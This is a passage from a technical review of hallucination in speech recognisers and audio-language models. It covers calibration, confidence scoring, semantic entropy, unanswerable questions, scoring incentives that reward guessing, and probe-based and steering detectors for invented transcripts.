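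Sayed and colleagues conclude that losing the connection to the audio is necessary for a fluent invention but not sufficient. Their results show that it isn't sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary is closer to a definition, since an invention is text that the audio doesn't support. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that the last block fails when a recogniser invents something in ordinary use.

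The two studies fit the explanation that when the audio stops constraining the output, a strong language prior makes the result fluent. A CTC model has hardly any such prior, so it produces garble. But this comparison is between different models with different training data. A better test would bypass the last encoder block in Whisper. If the explanation is right, Whisper should produce fluent sentences where the CTC model produced garble.

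### Teaching a recogniser to write nothing

Retraining the whole decoder on noise nearly eliminated the inventions, but a recogniser that never wrote anything would also score a WER of 100%. To a lesser degree, a Malaysian adaptation of Whisper turbo, whose training data included many clips without speech, also became less likely to write anything. In Zolkepli's tests it wrote words on 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 80.7% for the original turbo, but it recovered 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 68.0%.

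To fix this, Zolkepli trained the model on noise paired with an empty transcript, and on synthetic voices saying the stock phrases, such as "thank you for watching", transcribed correctly. Since the same text was now sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the model could tell the cases apart only by using the audio.

Zolkepli compared 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included the spoken phrases. In 31 pairs, the model trained with the phrases wrote words for fewer of the real clips without speech, and in 32 it recovered more of the spoken phrases. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips, down from 61.9%, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. Synthetic voices spoke the test phrases as well as the training phrases, so the gain in recovered phrases may be smaller with real speakers. The average character error rate across 58 languages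 also rose, from 30.5% to 39.8%.

### Inventions and mishearings

When a recording contains speech, counting words no longer identifies inventions. Frieske and Shi cite a recogniser that turned "millimeter roughly one twenty fifth of an inch" into "miller made her roughly one twenty fifths of an inch". This is a mishearing, and anyone who reads it aloud can guess what the speaker said, but its word error rate (WER) is 50%. If a recogniser transcribes a 100-word speech perfectly and then invents "thanks for watching", the WER is only 3%, because the formula counts all differences equally.

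The same applies to whole models. One of the recognisers that Frieske and Shi trained on mismatched data learned from different recordings, each paired with a different wrong transcript. Its average WER was 13.9%, not far above the 11.4% of the model trained without mismatches. But when they put a second of noise in front of each recording, the mismatched model hallucinated more, while the other hardly changed. Noise throughout a recording mostly caused mishearings rather than hallucinations.

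To find hallucinations, Frieske and Shi looked for transcripts that had a high word error rate, little similarity in meaning to the reference, and low perplexity, which indicates fluency. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) had a language model, GPT-4o mini, compare each transcript with its reference. On difficult examples, two people gave the same verdict 71% of the time, and GPT-4o mini agreed with a person 60% of the time. The rule based on similarity and fluency agreed with GPT-4o mini only 10% of the time.

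People disagree because some errors are both mishearings and inventions. In one transcript from Sayed and colleagues, birds that "still look like a dinosaur" became a woman with things that "look like a diamond sword". A judge model classed this as an invention. The new meaning has nothing to do with birds, but "diamond sword" sounds a lot like "dinosaur". Any exact hallucination rate for speech therefore depends on how the judge classifies such errors.

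### Unfamiliar recordings

Recognisers hallucinate more when recordings differ from those they learned from, which researchers call distribution shift. Atwany and colleagues tested 20 models on up to 1,000 recordings from each of several fields. These are some of the results for Whisper large-v3:

| Recordings | WER | Judged to be hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
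| Court hearings | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% |
| Air traffic control | 65.3% | 17.6% |
| Speech with noise designed to mislead recognisers | 33.3% | 49.8% |

The medical and court transcripts have almost the same WER, but the court transcripts contain more than three times as many hallucinations. The air traffic control transcripts have by far the highest WER, partly because Whisper writes "23" where the reference has "two three", a harmless difference.

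To measure how unfamiliar a set of recordings was, Atwany and colleagues compared a model's average hidden states $h_l$ at each of its $L$ layers for audiobooks ($s$) and for the new recordings ($t$):

$$\text{shift}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[h_l^{s}]-\mathbb{E}[h_l^{t}]\big\rVert^2$$

The hallucination rate rose further above the rate for audiobooks as this distance grew, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation with WER was slightly weaker. Both correlations cover few collections, which differ in noise, accent, vocabulary and speaking style all at once, so they don't show which difference matters. They do suggest that developers can't rely on a recogniser's low hallucination rate for audiobooks when they use it in a courtroom.

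The paper also concludes that models without a text-generating decoder hallucinate less, relative to their other errors. This holds for several collections but not all. HuBERT, one such model, had a hallucination rate of 29.5% on meetings, compared with 10.1% for Whisper large-v3. On the misleading noise, GPT-4o mini classified all of HuBERT's transcripts as hallucinations. HuBERT transcribes sound without a language model, so many of these transcripts may have been garbled text rather than fluent inventions.

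### Speech that makes no sense

These experiments mostly used sounds without speech, or sensible speech under difficult conditions, so they do not show whether a recogniser faithfully transcribes a person talking nonsense. The recordings from people with aphasia may include invented words, but Koenecke and colleagues counted what Whisper added and did not measure whether it preserved such words.

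The home recordings in the study by Atwany and colleagues come closer, because at least some of them contain meaningless strings of words. The small version of Whisper transcribed "hungry action hippos fruit" as "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?", which stays close to the sound. Large-v3 transcribed "ripped ocean jumper" as "Thank you." It had a WER of 32.4% and a hallucination rate of 15.8% on this collection. But the collection has no sensible sentences recorded in the same way, so we cannot tell how much the lack of meaning contributed.

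Zolkepli tested another kind of odd speech, clips that repeat one unit a known number of times. Large-v3 rarely wrote too many repetitions. The turbo version wrote at least 18 times too many in the worst 5% of clips, and its Malaysian adaptation wrote nothing for 58.0% of them. Repetition is only one kind of odd speech, and recognisers are known to handle it badly.

A direct test could follow the design of FaithC4, the collection of garbled pages. The same speakers would read ordinary sentences, those same words in random order, and pseudowords such as "sporgle", all in the same room and at the same speed. If a recogniser relies too much on its prior, it should replace more of the pseudowords with similar-sounding real words than the acoustic evidence justifies. Transcripts by human listeners would show how clearly each pseudoword can be heard in the recordings.

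## What a confidence score measures, and what it misses

Speech recognisers compute a probability for every token they write, so a program can attach a confidence score to each word of a transcript. A reader could then check the doubtful words against the recording and trust the rest. OpenAI's program for Whisper already rejects text whose tokens have a low average log probability, though stock phrases like "Thanks for watching" often pass. A score's usefulness depends on what it measures and how accurately it does so.

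### Calibration and calibration error

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to weather forecasting. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage.

Suppose a recogniser gives 100 words in a noisy recording a confidence of 0.95 each. If it were calibrated, about 95 of them would be right. In fact 70 are, so there are 30 errors where the scores implied five, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.25. The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts all $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by their confidence and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

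$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

For the 100 noisy words alone, the ECE is 0.25. If we add 900 words from a quiet part of the recording, also with a confidence of 0.95, and 855 of them are right, the bin holds 925 correct words out of 1,000 and the ECE falls to 0.025. The noisy words are as unreliable as before, but the average no longer shows it. Some researchers also report the maximum calibration error (MCE), the largest gap in any bin, but here it is also 0.025 because all the words are in the same bin. To see the difference, one has to test noisy and quiet speech separately.

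Good calibration doesn't make a score good at finding errors. If the recogniser had given each of the 100 noisy words a confidence of 0.70, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could tell from the scores which 30 words were wrong, and the AUROC would be 0.5.

Calibration also doesn't prevent a model from making things up. A model with no information about a stranger's birthday can be perfectly calibrated by giving every date a probability of 1/365, but if it names a date, it will almost always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that the initial training on text pushes models towards calibration and that later training can undo it. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

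### The event a score refers to

A confidence score can only be calibrated for a particular event, which for a transcript is usually that a word matches what the speaker said. One of the home recordings in the study by Atwany and colleagues contains the words "hungry action hippos fruit". A recogniser could give all four words a confidence of 0.95 and get all four right. The scores would predict accuracy well, but they would not show that the phrase makes no sense. A sensible sentence on a bad telephone line could get much lower scores.

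A raw token probability only estimates how likely a token is to come next in the kind of transcript the model learned from. If the training subtitles often showed a translator's credit over closing music, a high probability for a credit over music may be well calibrated for such subtitles, even though the credit is wrong as a record of what somebody said. Each probability also depends on the earlier words, so a high probability for "for" after "Thanks" can't show that "Thanks" was a mistake.

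A recogniser gives no score to words it leaves out, so a transcript missing half a sentence can have high confidence throughout.

Developers have several ways of getting a confidence score, and these fail in different circumstances:

| Signal | Where the number comes from | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The probability the model gave the token it wrote | Words with close rivals | Errors that the language prior makes probable |
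| Trained confidence module | A small network trained on transcripts with known errors | Patterns that accompanied errors in its training data | Errors in unfamiliar recordings |
| Stated confidence | The model's written estimate, such as "90%" | Uncertainty the model can report when asked | Errors the model also endorses when asked |
| Disagreement between samples | Several answers to the same input | Guesses that change from one answer to the next | Errors that recur in every answer |

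### Whisper's confidence in noise

Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, measured how reliable Whisper's token probabilities remain as noise increases. They mixed each of 400 recorded sentences with noise at 29 levels. The noise had the frequencies and rhythm of speech but contained no words. At the mildest level the speech was ten times as powerful as the noise (+10 decibels), and at the harshest the noise was about 63 times as powerful as the speech (−18 decibels).

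They called a token overconfident if it was wrong and had a probability of at least 0.7. They trained a small network to find such tokens and lower their confidence by temperature scaling. This divides the model's raw scores by a number greater than 1 before converting them to probabilities. If two candidate words have raw scores of 3 and 0, the first has a probability of 95%. Dividing both scores by 3 lowers that to 73%, but the first word is still the more probable one, so the transcript doesn't change.

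| Speech relative to noise | Calibration error, before → after | Overconfident tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| +5 to +10 dB | 0.041 → 0.034 | 5.0% → 3.9% |
| 0 to +5 dB | 0.036 → 0.046 | 5.0% → 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 0.038 → 0.076 | 5.1% → 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 0.057 → 0.052 | 8.1% → 5.4% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 0.112 → 0.061 | 12.7% → 7.6% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 0.240 → 0.135 | 22.4% → 10.2% |

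Whisper's word error rate began to rise quickly once the noise was stronger than the speech, but it stayed well calibrated until the noise was at least three times as strong. Between those two levels, Whisper made more mistakes and its confidence fell to match. In the worst noise, more than a fifth of all tokens were wrong but had high confidence.

The correction helped most in that noise. At moderate noise levels, where Whisper had been well calibrated, the correction doubled the calibration error in one range, which the paper calls mild degradation. The correction also barely improved Whisper's ability to separate right tokens from wrong ones. Over the noisier half of the recordings, it lowered the equal error rate, at which the share of wrong tokens accepted matches the share of right tokens rejected, from 28.8% to 27.8%.

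Huo and colleagues removed obvious hallucinations before the analysis, using signs such as a low average log probability or a high no-speech probability. Their results therefore mainly concern mishearings, and calibration might look worse with the hallucinations included.

### Trained confidence modules

Many recognisers use beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts and finally chooses the one with the best total score, so it can choose a token that wasn't the most probable at its step. Suppose "back" has a probability of 0.55 at some point and "bass" 0.40, but the sounds that follow fit "bassoon" much better. The search chooses "bassoon", but the confidence of its first token, "bass", is still 0.40. A token that ranked second can't have a probability above one half, and one that ranked third can't have more than a third, even when it is correct.

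*Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026) presents a module that corrects for this. For each token, the module takes the token's score and rank, the total scores of the tokens before and after it, and the four highest scores at that step. A network with only about 600 parameters turns these eight numbers into a confidence estimate. It is trained on transcripts with each token marked right or wrong by comparison with the reference.

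The recogniser and the module both learned from audiobooks. Jia and Van hamme tested them on other audiobooks and on Common Voice, a collection of short recordings by volunteers. These are the maximum calibration errors:

| Test | Raw probability | Trained module |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, audiobooks | 20.04% | 4.50% |
| Tokens, Common Voice | 34.77% | 19.59% |
| Words, audiobooks | 17.91% | 8.17% |
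| Words, Common Voice | 47.21% | 32.78% |

The module improved on raw probability everywhere, but its error on unfamiliar recordings was still large. With a gap of 32.78 points, a group of words with an average confidence of 90% might be right only 57% of the time. The recogniser also did far worse on these recordings, with a word error rate (WER) of 45.8%, compared with 4.6% on audiobooks. Retraining only the module on 20,000 Common Voice recordings lowered the maximum error to 6.67% for tokens and 12.15% for words, so the method works if there are transcripts of the right kind of speech to train it on.

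Better calibration again didn't mean better detection. The module separated correct from incorrect words in audiobooks with an AUROC of 0.899, slightly below the 0.931 of raw probability. Jia and Van hamme also note that the module uses only the winning transcript, so its score can't reflect whether a quite different transcript scored almost as well.

Earlier work found the same weakness on unfamiliar speech. In *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a confidence module on audiobooks to judge whole utterances. Its error rate was roughly half that of raw probability on audiobooks and recorded talks, but only 23% lower on telephone conversations. They then added unlabelled recordings of the unfamiliar type of speech, treating the recogniser's own transcripts as correct, and a language model trained on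 text of the same type. This helped on both talks and telephone calls, although the text for telephone calls came from human transcripts of such conversations.

Nonsense is likely to be unfamiliar to any module trained on ordinary speech. A developer could add nonsense to the training data, but would still have to decide what the module should predict. If the module is trained to predict whether each word has been transcribed correctly, and it learns well, it will give high confidence to correctly transcribed nonsense.

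The same applies to predictors that examine the input before a model answers. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) used a sentence's surprisal and entropy, along with two related measures, to predict whether a language model would misjudge an idiom or metaphor in it. Combining the measures worked better than using average log probability or oddballness, which often caught none of the larger models' errors on the hardest collections. But the predictor learned which sentences a given model gets wrong, and a sentence can be difficult for a model and still make sense.

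### Asking the model how sure it is

Researchers can also ask a chat model to state in words its confidence in an entire answer, which is hard to represent with token probabilities. In a common variant called P(True), they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and read off the probability of the token for "true".

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models act on the confidence they state. Moon gave 1,000 trivia questions to 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below some threshold. A model that followed its stated confidence would answer every question when that confidence was above the threshold and none when it was below, a difference of 100 percentage points in how often it answered. The actual difference was about 6 points, and it was no longer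 reliably detectable when a simpler program graded the answers. In these small models, stated confidence clearly did not control whether they answered.

The obvious weakness of P(True) is that the same model answers the question and judges the answer. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) tested it on three models that answer questions about sounds. On ordinary questions, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.82. On questions about sounds that might not be in the recording, the three models' AUROCs were 0.71, 0.55 and 0.44, the last of which is worse than guessing.

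### Semantic entropy

If a model is guessing, its guesses may change when it answers the same question again. Comparing the wording of several answers is a poor way to detect this, because "Paris" and "the French capital" differ in wording but not in meaning. Semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same. In the version Kuan and colleagues describe, two answers belong together if a language model judges that each implies the other. If group $k$ has a probability of $p_k$, the entropy is

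$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

In the simplest version, $p_k$ is the share of the answers that fall in group $k$. If ten answers all mean Paris, the entropy is zero. If five mean Paris, three Lyon and two Nice, it is 1.03.

Kuan and colleagues found that semantic entropy was one of the best signals on general questions about audio, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84. Entropy calculated from the probabilities of whole answers scored 0.54 to 0.72. On AQUA-Bench, which includes questions that can't be answered from the audio, semantic entropy scored 0.71 to 0.83, but no method was best for all three models.

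The method works best when a model lacks the knowledge to answer and gives arbitrary answers that conflict from one attempt to the next. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls this confabulation. The method fails if the model makes the same mistake every time.

### Questions a recording does not answer

Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, studied sensible questions that the recording does not answer. Such a question might ask for a detail that the recording omits about a person it mentions. Any definite answer is unsupported, as when one model named Johann Gutenberg as the printer of Luther's writings of 1521.

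They compared Qwen2-Audio, which answers the question directly from the sound, with a cascade in which Whisper transcribes the recording and Qwen2.5, a text model of similar size, answers from the transcript alone. They reasoned that if the cascade abstained correctly where Qwen2-Audio did not, the sound must have contained the necessary information, and Qwen2-Audio's failure would lie in its reasoning.

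Their first test had 100 questions about passages read by a synthetic voice. A model had written the 40 unanswerable ones, and people had checked them. With a plain prompt, Qwen2-Audio answered 92.5% of these and the cascade 62.5%. With an instruction to say so if the audio did not provide the information, the rates fell to 17.5% and 2.5%. But Qwen2-Audio then also refused 61.7% of the answerable questions, while the cascade refused only 6.7% and so seemed to abstain mostly when it should.

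The researchers then repeated the test with 40 human speakers and 376 questions written by people, 235 of them unanswerable. Crowdworkers had written the unanswerable ones to look answerable. Finally, to separate the effect of the voice from that of the questions, they put the same 214 questions to both systems twice, once with a synthetic and once with a human recording of each passage. These are the shares of unanswerable questions that the systems answered despite the instruction to abstain:

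| Test | Qwen2-Audio | Whisper and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic voice, model-written questions | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Human voices, human-written questions | 69.8% | 67.7% |
| Paired test, synthetic voice | 78.6% | 11.1% |
| Paired test, human voices | 72.2% | 65.9% |

The cascade's advantage depended on the synthetic voice. For Qwen2-Audio, the voice made no significant difference, and the harder questions seem to explain most of the change, although the first test also differed from the others in its passages and the length of its recordings.

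Nesterenko and colleagues trace the cascade's failure to transcription. In the human recordings, Whisper turned "Monterey" into "Ontario" and "Khanbaliq" into "Can Balik". The text model received only the transcript, so the change must have come through the transcript. But a mangled name explains a missed answer more easily than an invented one, and the paper doesn't show which errors led to inventions. Giving the text model a corrected transcript of the human recordings would help to find out. The text model also had no access to Whisper's confidence in each word, so nothing marked "Ontario" as less certain than any other word.

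### The same verdict ten times

The researchers also sampled ten answers from Qwen2-Audio for each of the 235 unanswerable questions. On 92% of the questions, the model either answered all ten times or abstained all ten times. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.506 at predicting which questions the model would answer, no better than chance. A linear probe on the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, reached 0.773.

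Nesterenko and colleagues conclude that the model's samples agree because it invents the same answer every time. The 92% figure doesn't quite establish this, because any definite answer to an unanswerable question gets the same verdict, so ten different invented answers would count as agreement. The semantic entropy result is better evidence. If the invented answers had varied, their entropy would have been higher than that of repeated abstentions, and the score would have been above chance.

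The probe's AUROC is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.671 to 0.863, partly because only 25 of the 235 questions were negative cases, in which the model did not give an unsupported answer. Each of these accounts for 0.04 of the AUROC. The score is also the best of 16 combinations of layer and position, although several others scored between 0.73 and 0.77. The interval for semantic entropy, 0.405 to 0.600, doesn't overlap with the probe's, but the probe had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, which semantic entropy doesn't use.

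A larger problem for practical use is that the researchers trained and tested the probe only on unanswerable questions, where it estimates whether the model will answer anyway. In practice, nobody sorts the questions beforehand. If the probe mainly detects that the model is about to answer, it could also flag questions the recording does answer, and a program that blocked those replies would be useless. Nesterenko and colleagues propose the probe as a gate before answering but did not test it as one.

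Semantic entropy did much better on AQUA-Bench, but the task there was to separate right answers from wrong ones across answerable and unanswerable questions. The models also chose from a list of options, and the sounds did not include speech. The result of 0.506 therefore shows that comparing samples can fail completely when a model consistently answers what it should not, but it doesn't show that the method is useless in general.

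### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation for why models answer when they could abstain. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. Its expected score for answering is

$$0.6\times 1+0.4\times 0=0.6$$

and its score for abstaining is 0, so it should answer. The same would be true at 1%. If a wrong answer instead costs 3 points, the expected score is

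$$0.6\times 1-0.4\times 3=-0.6$$

and abstaining is better. In general, with a penalty of $L$ and a probability $p$ of being right, answering pays if $p-(1-p)L>0$, or

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 3 therefore makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above 75%. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 as the penalty for that threshold.) Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers choose between models and training methods partly by scores on such tests, so a method that makes a model abstain when it should may appear to make the model worse.

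They propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering. They also tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so it would lower a model's score on an ordinary test, but it improved all four models' scores when penalties were stated. The questions were about obscure facts, where guesses tend to vary, and the safeguard would do less against an error that a model repeats every time.

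Moon found that the small open models responded to the wording of the rule rather than to the stakes. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Even when Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold, changing the threshold had almost no effect.

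Rewarding models during training for saying "I don't know" may work better than instructing them to say it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards of this kind significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### Whether the argument covers senseless input

The argument assumes that there is a right answer and the model may not know it. "How many corners does Tuesday have?" has no right answer. A model that is certain of this gains nothing by guessing, since a guess and an abstention both score 0. But a model that is unsure whether the question makes sense can have an incentive to guess. Let $q$ be the probability that the question makes sense, and $r$ the probability that the model answers correctly if it does. A guess has an expected score of $qr$,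 which is above 0 whenever $q$ and $r$ both are.

Suppose the test instead gives a point for correctly saying that a question makes no sense. Objecting then has an expected score of $1-q$, and is the better choice if $1-q>qr$. With $q=0.5$ and $r=0.6$, objecting has an expected score of 0.5 and guessing 0.3. Ordinary tests contain almost no nonsense, so $q$ is close to 1 and a model optimised for them learns to answer. BullshitBench contains only nonsense, so $q$ is 0 and a model that always objects gets full marks. A test must include both kinds of question to reward a model for telling them apart.

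A penalty for wrong answers would make models more cautious about nonsense too, because no answer to it is likely to be right. But they could avoid the penalty by saying "I don't know" whenever they were in doubt. A user who asks about a medical condition that doesn't exist needs to hear that it doesn't exist, but "I don't know" suggests that someone else might know how to treat it.

Recognisers face a related incentive from the word error rate. Suppose a recogniser suspects that there is a word at some point in the recording. Let $q$ now be the probability that someone did speak a word there, and $r$ the probability of guessing it correctly if so. Leaving a blank costs one error if there was a word, so $q$ errors on average. Guessing costs one error unless there was a word and the guess is right, so $1-qr$ errors. Guessing is therefore better if

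$$q>\frac{1}{1+r}$$

With $r=0.6$, guessing is better than leaving a blank whenever $q$ is above 0.625. If someone is certainly speaking, guessing is better even when the chance of being right is slim. WER does penalise words invented during silence, but only if the test recordings contain silence, and many collections are almost entirely speech.

WER gives no credit for flagging problems. If the scoring program treats "[inaudible]" as a word, it always counts as one error, which is never better than a guess or a blank. If a recogniser transcribed a nonsensical speech perfectly and added a note that the words made no sense, the note would worsen its score, because every word of the note would count as an insertion.

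## Whether a system could detect the nonsense it transcribes

A transcriber that reports problems needs to test separately whether the audio or image supports each stretch of text and whether the text makes sense. The two results together determine what to do with the text.

| Supported by the input? | Makes sense? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Pass it on |
| Yes | No | Reproduce it exactly, with a note that the original reads this way |
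| No | Yes | Withhold it and mark the gap |
| No | No | Ask for a repetition or a better scan |

The support test should come first, because whether an unsupported sentence makes sense is not evidence about the speaker. The last two rows are rules of thumb. An invented sentence often appears where nobody was speaking, so there is nothing to repeat, whereas garble suggests that the system failed to decode something. Asking the speaker to repeat is therefore the better choice for garble, and also for an invented sentence if somebody was speaking at the time.

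A false alarm does more harm when a method suppresses suspect segments than when it flags them. A flag leaves the text in place with a warning, which someone can check by listening for a few seconds. Suppression deletes or replaces the text, so readers lose something a person said and can't tell that it is missing.

### Checking for speech first

The simplest support check is a voice activity detector, which uses only the sound. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) tested the detector in WhisperX, a program built around Whisper, on three collections of everyday sounds. Without the detector, Whisper large-v3 produced text for an average of 47.2% of the clips, even after discarding those with a no-speech probability above 0.6. The detector lowered the average to 5.2%. Deleting stock phrases from the finished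 transcripts lowered it only to 44.1%, though the phrase list came from a small set of sounds.

The detector rejected none of 5,559 audiobook recordings, and the word error rate on the clearer ones fell from 4.06% to 2.67%. Recordings of quiet voices and bad telephone lines would be a harder test.

A voice detector cannot check what the speaker said. It would pass the recording in which Aunt Rachel replaced Captain Lake, because somebody was talking. But a system could use the detector's time stamps to add a note such as "no speech from 2:10 to 2:40".

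### Probes that flag a segment

When somebody is speaking, a check for nonsense has to compare the transcript with the audio. The recogniser's hidden states reflect both, so a probe on them is a candidate that needs little compute.

Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, trained linear probes on Whisper's encoder, which finishes its work before the decoder writes a word. They used recordings of noise and everyday sounds, and the probes had to predict which clips would get past Whisper's own safeguards. They also trained probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that re-expresses a hidden state $h$ as a much longer list $z$, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs the state from it:

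$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list for Whisper large-v3 has 10,240 features, of which 50 are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature then corresponds to one recognisable property of the sound.

The average AUROC across the encoder's layers was 0.77 with the ordinary states and 0.80 with the autoencoder's features. Deeper layers gave better results, and 50 to 100 features were enough. The results depended heavily on the training sounds, and a probe trained on only 930 noise clips had an AUROC of 0.56 on another collection, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

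These probes can recognise noises likely to fool Whisper. But Aparin and colleagues did not test them as detectors on speech, so the results don't show whether the probes can tell a faithful transcript from an invented one.

Probes on the decoder come closer to that. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that a linear probe on Whisper's last decoder state can separate perfect transcripts from very bad ones, but leaving out the transcripts in between makes the task easier. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from company earnings calls. They ran seven recognisers on 3,611 short segments and had annotators mark every word or phrase with no phonetic counterpart in the audio.

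Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, used these annotations to compare detectors for Whisper large-v3:

| Detector | Needs a correct reference transcript? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's three built-in measures | No | 23.6% |
| Language model reading the transcript | No | 32.8% |
| Text statistics | No | 37.7% |
| Language model comparing transcript and reference | Yes | 58.7% |
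| Network reading the decoder's states | No | 62.1% |
| Text statistics, including comparisons with the reference | Yes | 62.8% |
| The last two combined | Yes | 68.3% |

The network that reads the decoder's states processes them in order, from the first token to the last. It caught 67% of the segments with invented text, and 58% of the segments it flagged contained some. Its AUROC was 0.85 on the test segments, slightly lower than the 0.876 in cross-validation. Linear probes also worked fairly well, with AUROCs of up to 0.82 in the middle layers.

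The combined detector scored best, but half of it depends on a correct transcript, so nobody could use it on a new recording. The network on the decoder's states was clearly the best of the detectors that work without a correct transcript.

Page readers can use similar probes to decide when to abstain. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) asked two vision-language models questions about text in documents, charts, street scenes and videos. They trained a small classifier at each layer to predict whether the model's answer was right, and let the five best classifiers vote. They counted how often a system chose correctly, either by answering when its answer was right or by abstaining when it was wrong.

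| Method | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 43% | 50% |
| Token probability | 67% | 66% |
| Agreement among five answers | 65% | 71% |
| Model trained to judge the answer | 72% | 67% |
| Voting probes | 75% | 73% |

Qwen answered almost every question despite the instruction. The probes did best for both models, but only when their training data resembled the test data. After training on charts, maps and web pages, Qwen's probes made the right decision in only 54% of cases on the other three collections, compared with 68% for agreement among answers. Probes trained on the most varied collection transferred better, at 67% against 63%. An archive would therefore need labelled examples from its own documents. The questions also had short answers, whereas a probe for whole pages would have to locate the bad words too.

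Yao and colleagues argue that the probes learn a general sign of uncertainty. To test this, they masked or blurred the text, asked about text that was not there, or made the model's answer start with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". In these cases, probes trained on the original images were right about whether to abstain 82.5% of the time on average. But most of the model's answers in these cases are probably wrong, so a probe that always abstained might also have scored well.

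### Methods that suppress or replace the text

A developer can also change the hidden states so that the recogniser writes less. Aparin and colleagues took the ten autoencoder features that best predicted hallucination and shifted them in the opposite direction in the last encoder layer. The share of clips that got past Whisper's safeguards fell from 86.9% to 29.0%, while WER on clear English speech rose only from 2.11% to 2.38%. But on one collection of Chinese speech, the character error rate rose from 9.3% to 42.9%. The autoencoder itself caused part of this increase, because reconstructing the states without shifting them already raised the average to 19.1%. The team suspects that the autoencoder never learned from Chinese speech.

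A probe doesn't carry this risk because it reads the states without altering them. If it misjudges Chinese, it raises false alarms but leaves the transcript unchanged.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed the decoder instead. They collected its states for sounds over which Whisper invented text and for sounds over which it correctly wrote nothing. From the differences they extracted the four directions that best separated the two groups, and they removed those directions from each hidden state $h$:

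$$\tilde h = h-\alpha\,(hB^{\top})B$$

The rows of $B$ are the four directions, and $\alpha$ sets how much of them to remove. The change raises the no-speech probability, so the program discards more of the invented text. To protect real speech, the change was applied only when Whisper's first attempt gave a no-speech probability of at least 0.05.

This lowered the average share of noise clips for which Whisper wrote text from 47.2% to 4.1%, slightly better than the voice detector's 5.2%. But Whisper now rejected 2.9% of the clearer audiobook recordings and 1.4% of the more difficult ones. Without the gate, it wrote text for only 0.9% of the noise clips but rejected more than 10% of the speech.

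Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala call the gated version a favourable trade-off, but their own figures favour the voice detector. At these rates, if 1,000 of 10,000 segments contained no speech, the projection would leave about 41 invented transcripts and reject about 190 spoken segments. The voice detector would leave about 52 and reject none. They suggest keeping the rejected segments for another attempt or for human review. The method would then flag segments instead of discarding them, and the 190 spoken segments would take time to review but would not be lost.

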